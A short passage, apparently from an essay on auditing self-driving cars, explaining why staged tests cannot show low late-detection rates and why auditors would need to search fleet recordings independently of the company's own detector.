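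Passing would rule out gross failures, but it wouldn't show that a car was safe enough, because even one late detection in 1,000 encounters could be too many. Showing a late-detection rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters per group, far too many to stage. Companies with large fleets may already have that many in their driving records. An auditor would have to search the raw recordings independently, because using the company's detector would leave out the people it had missed.
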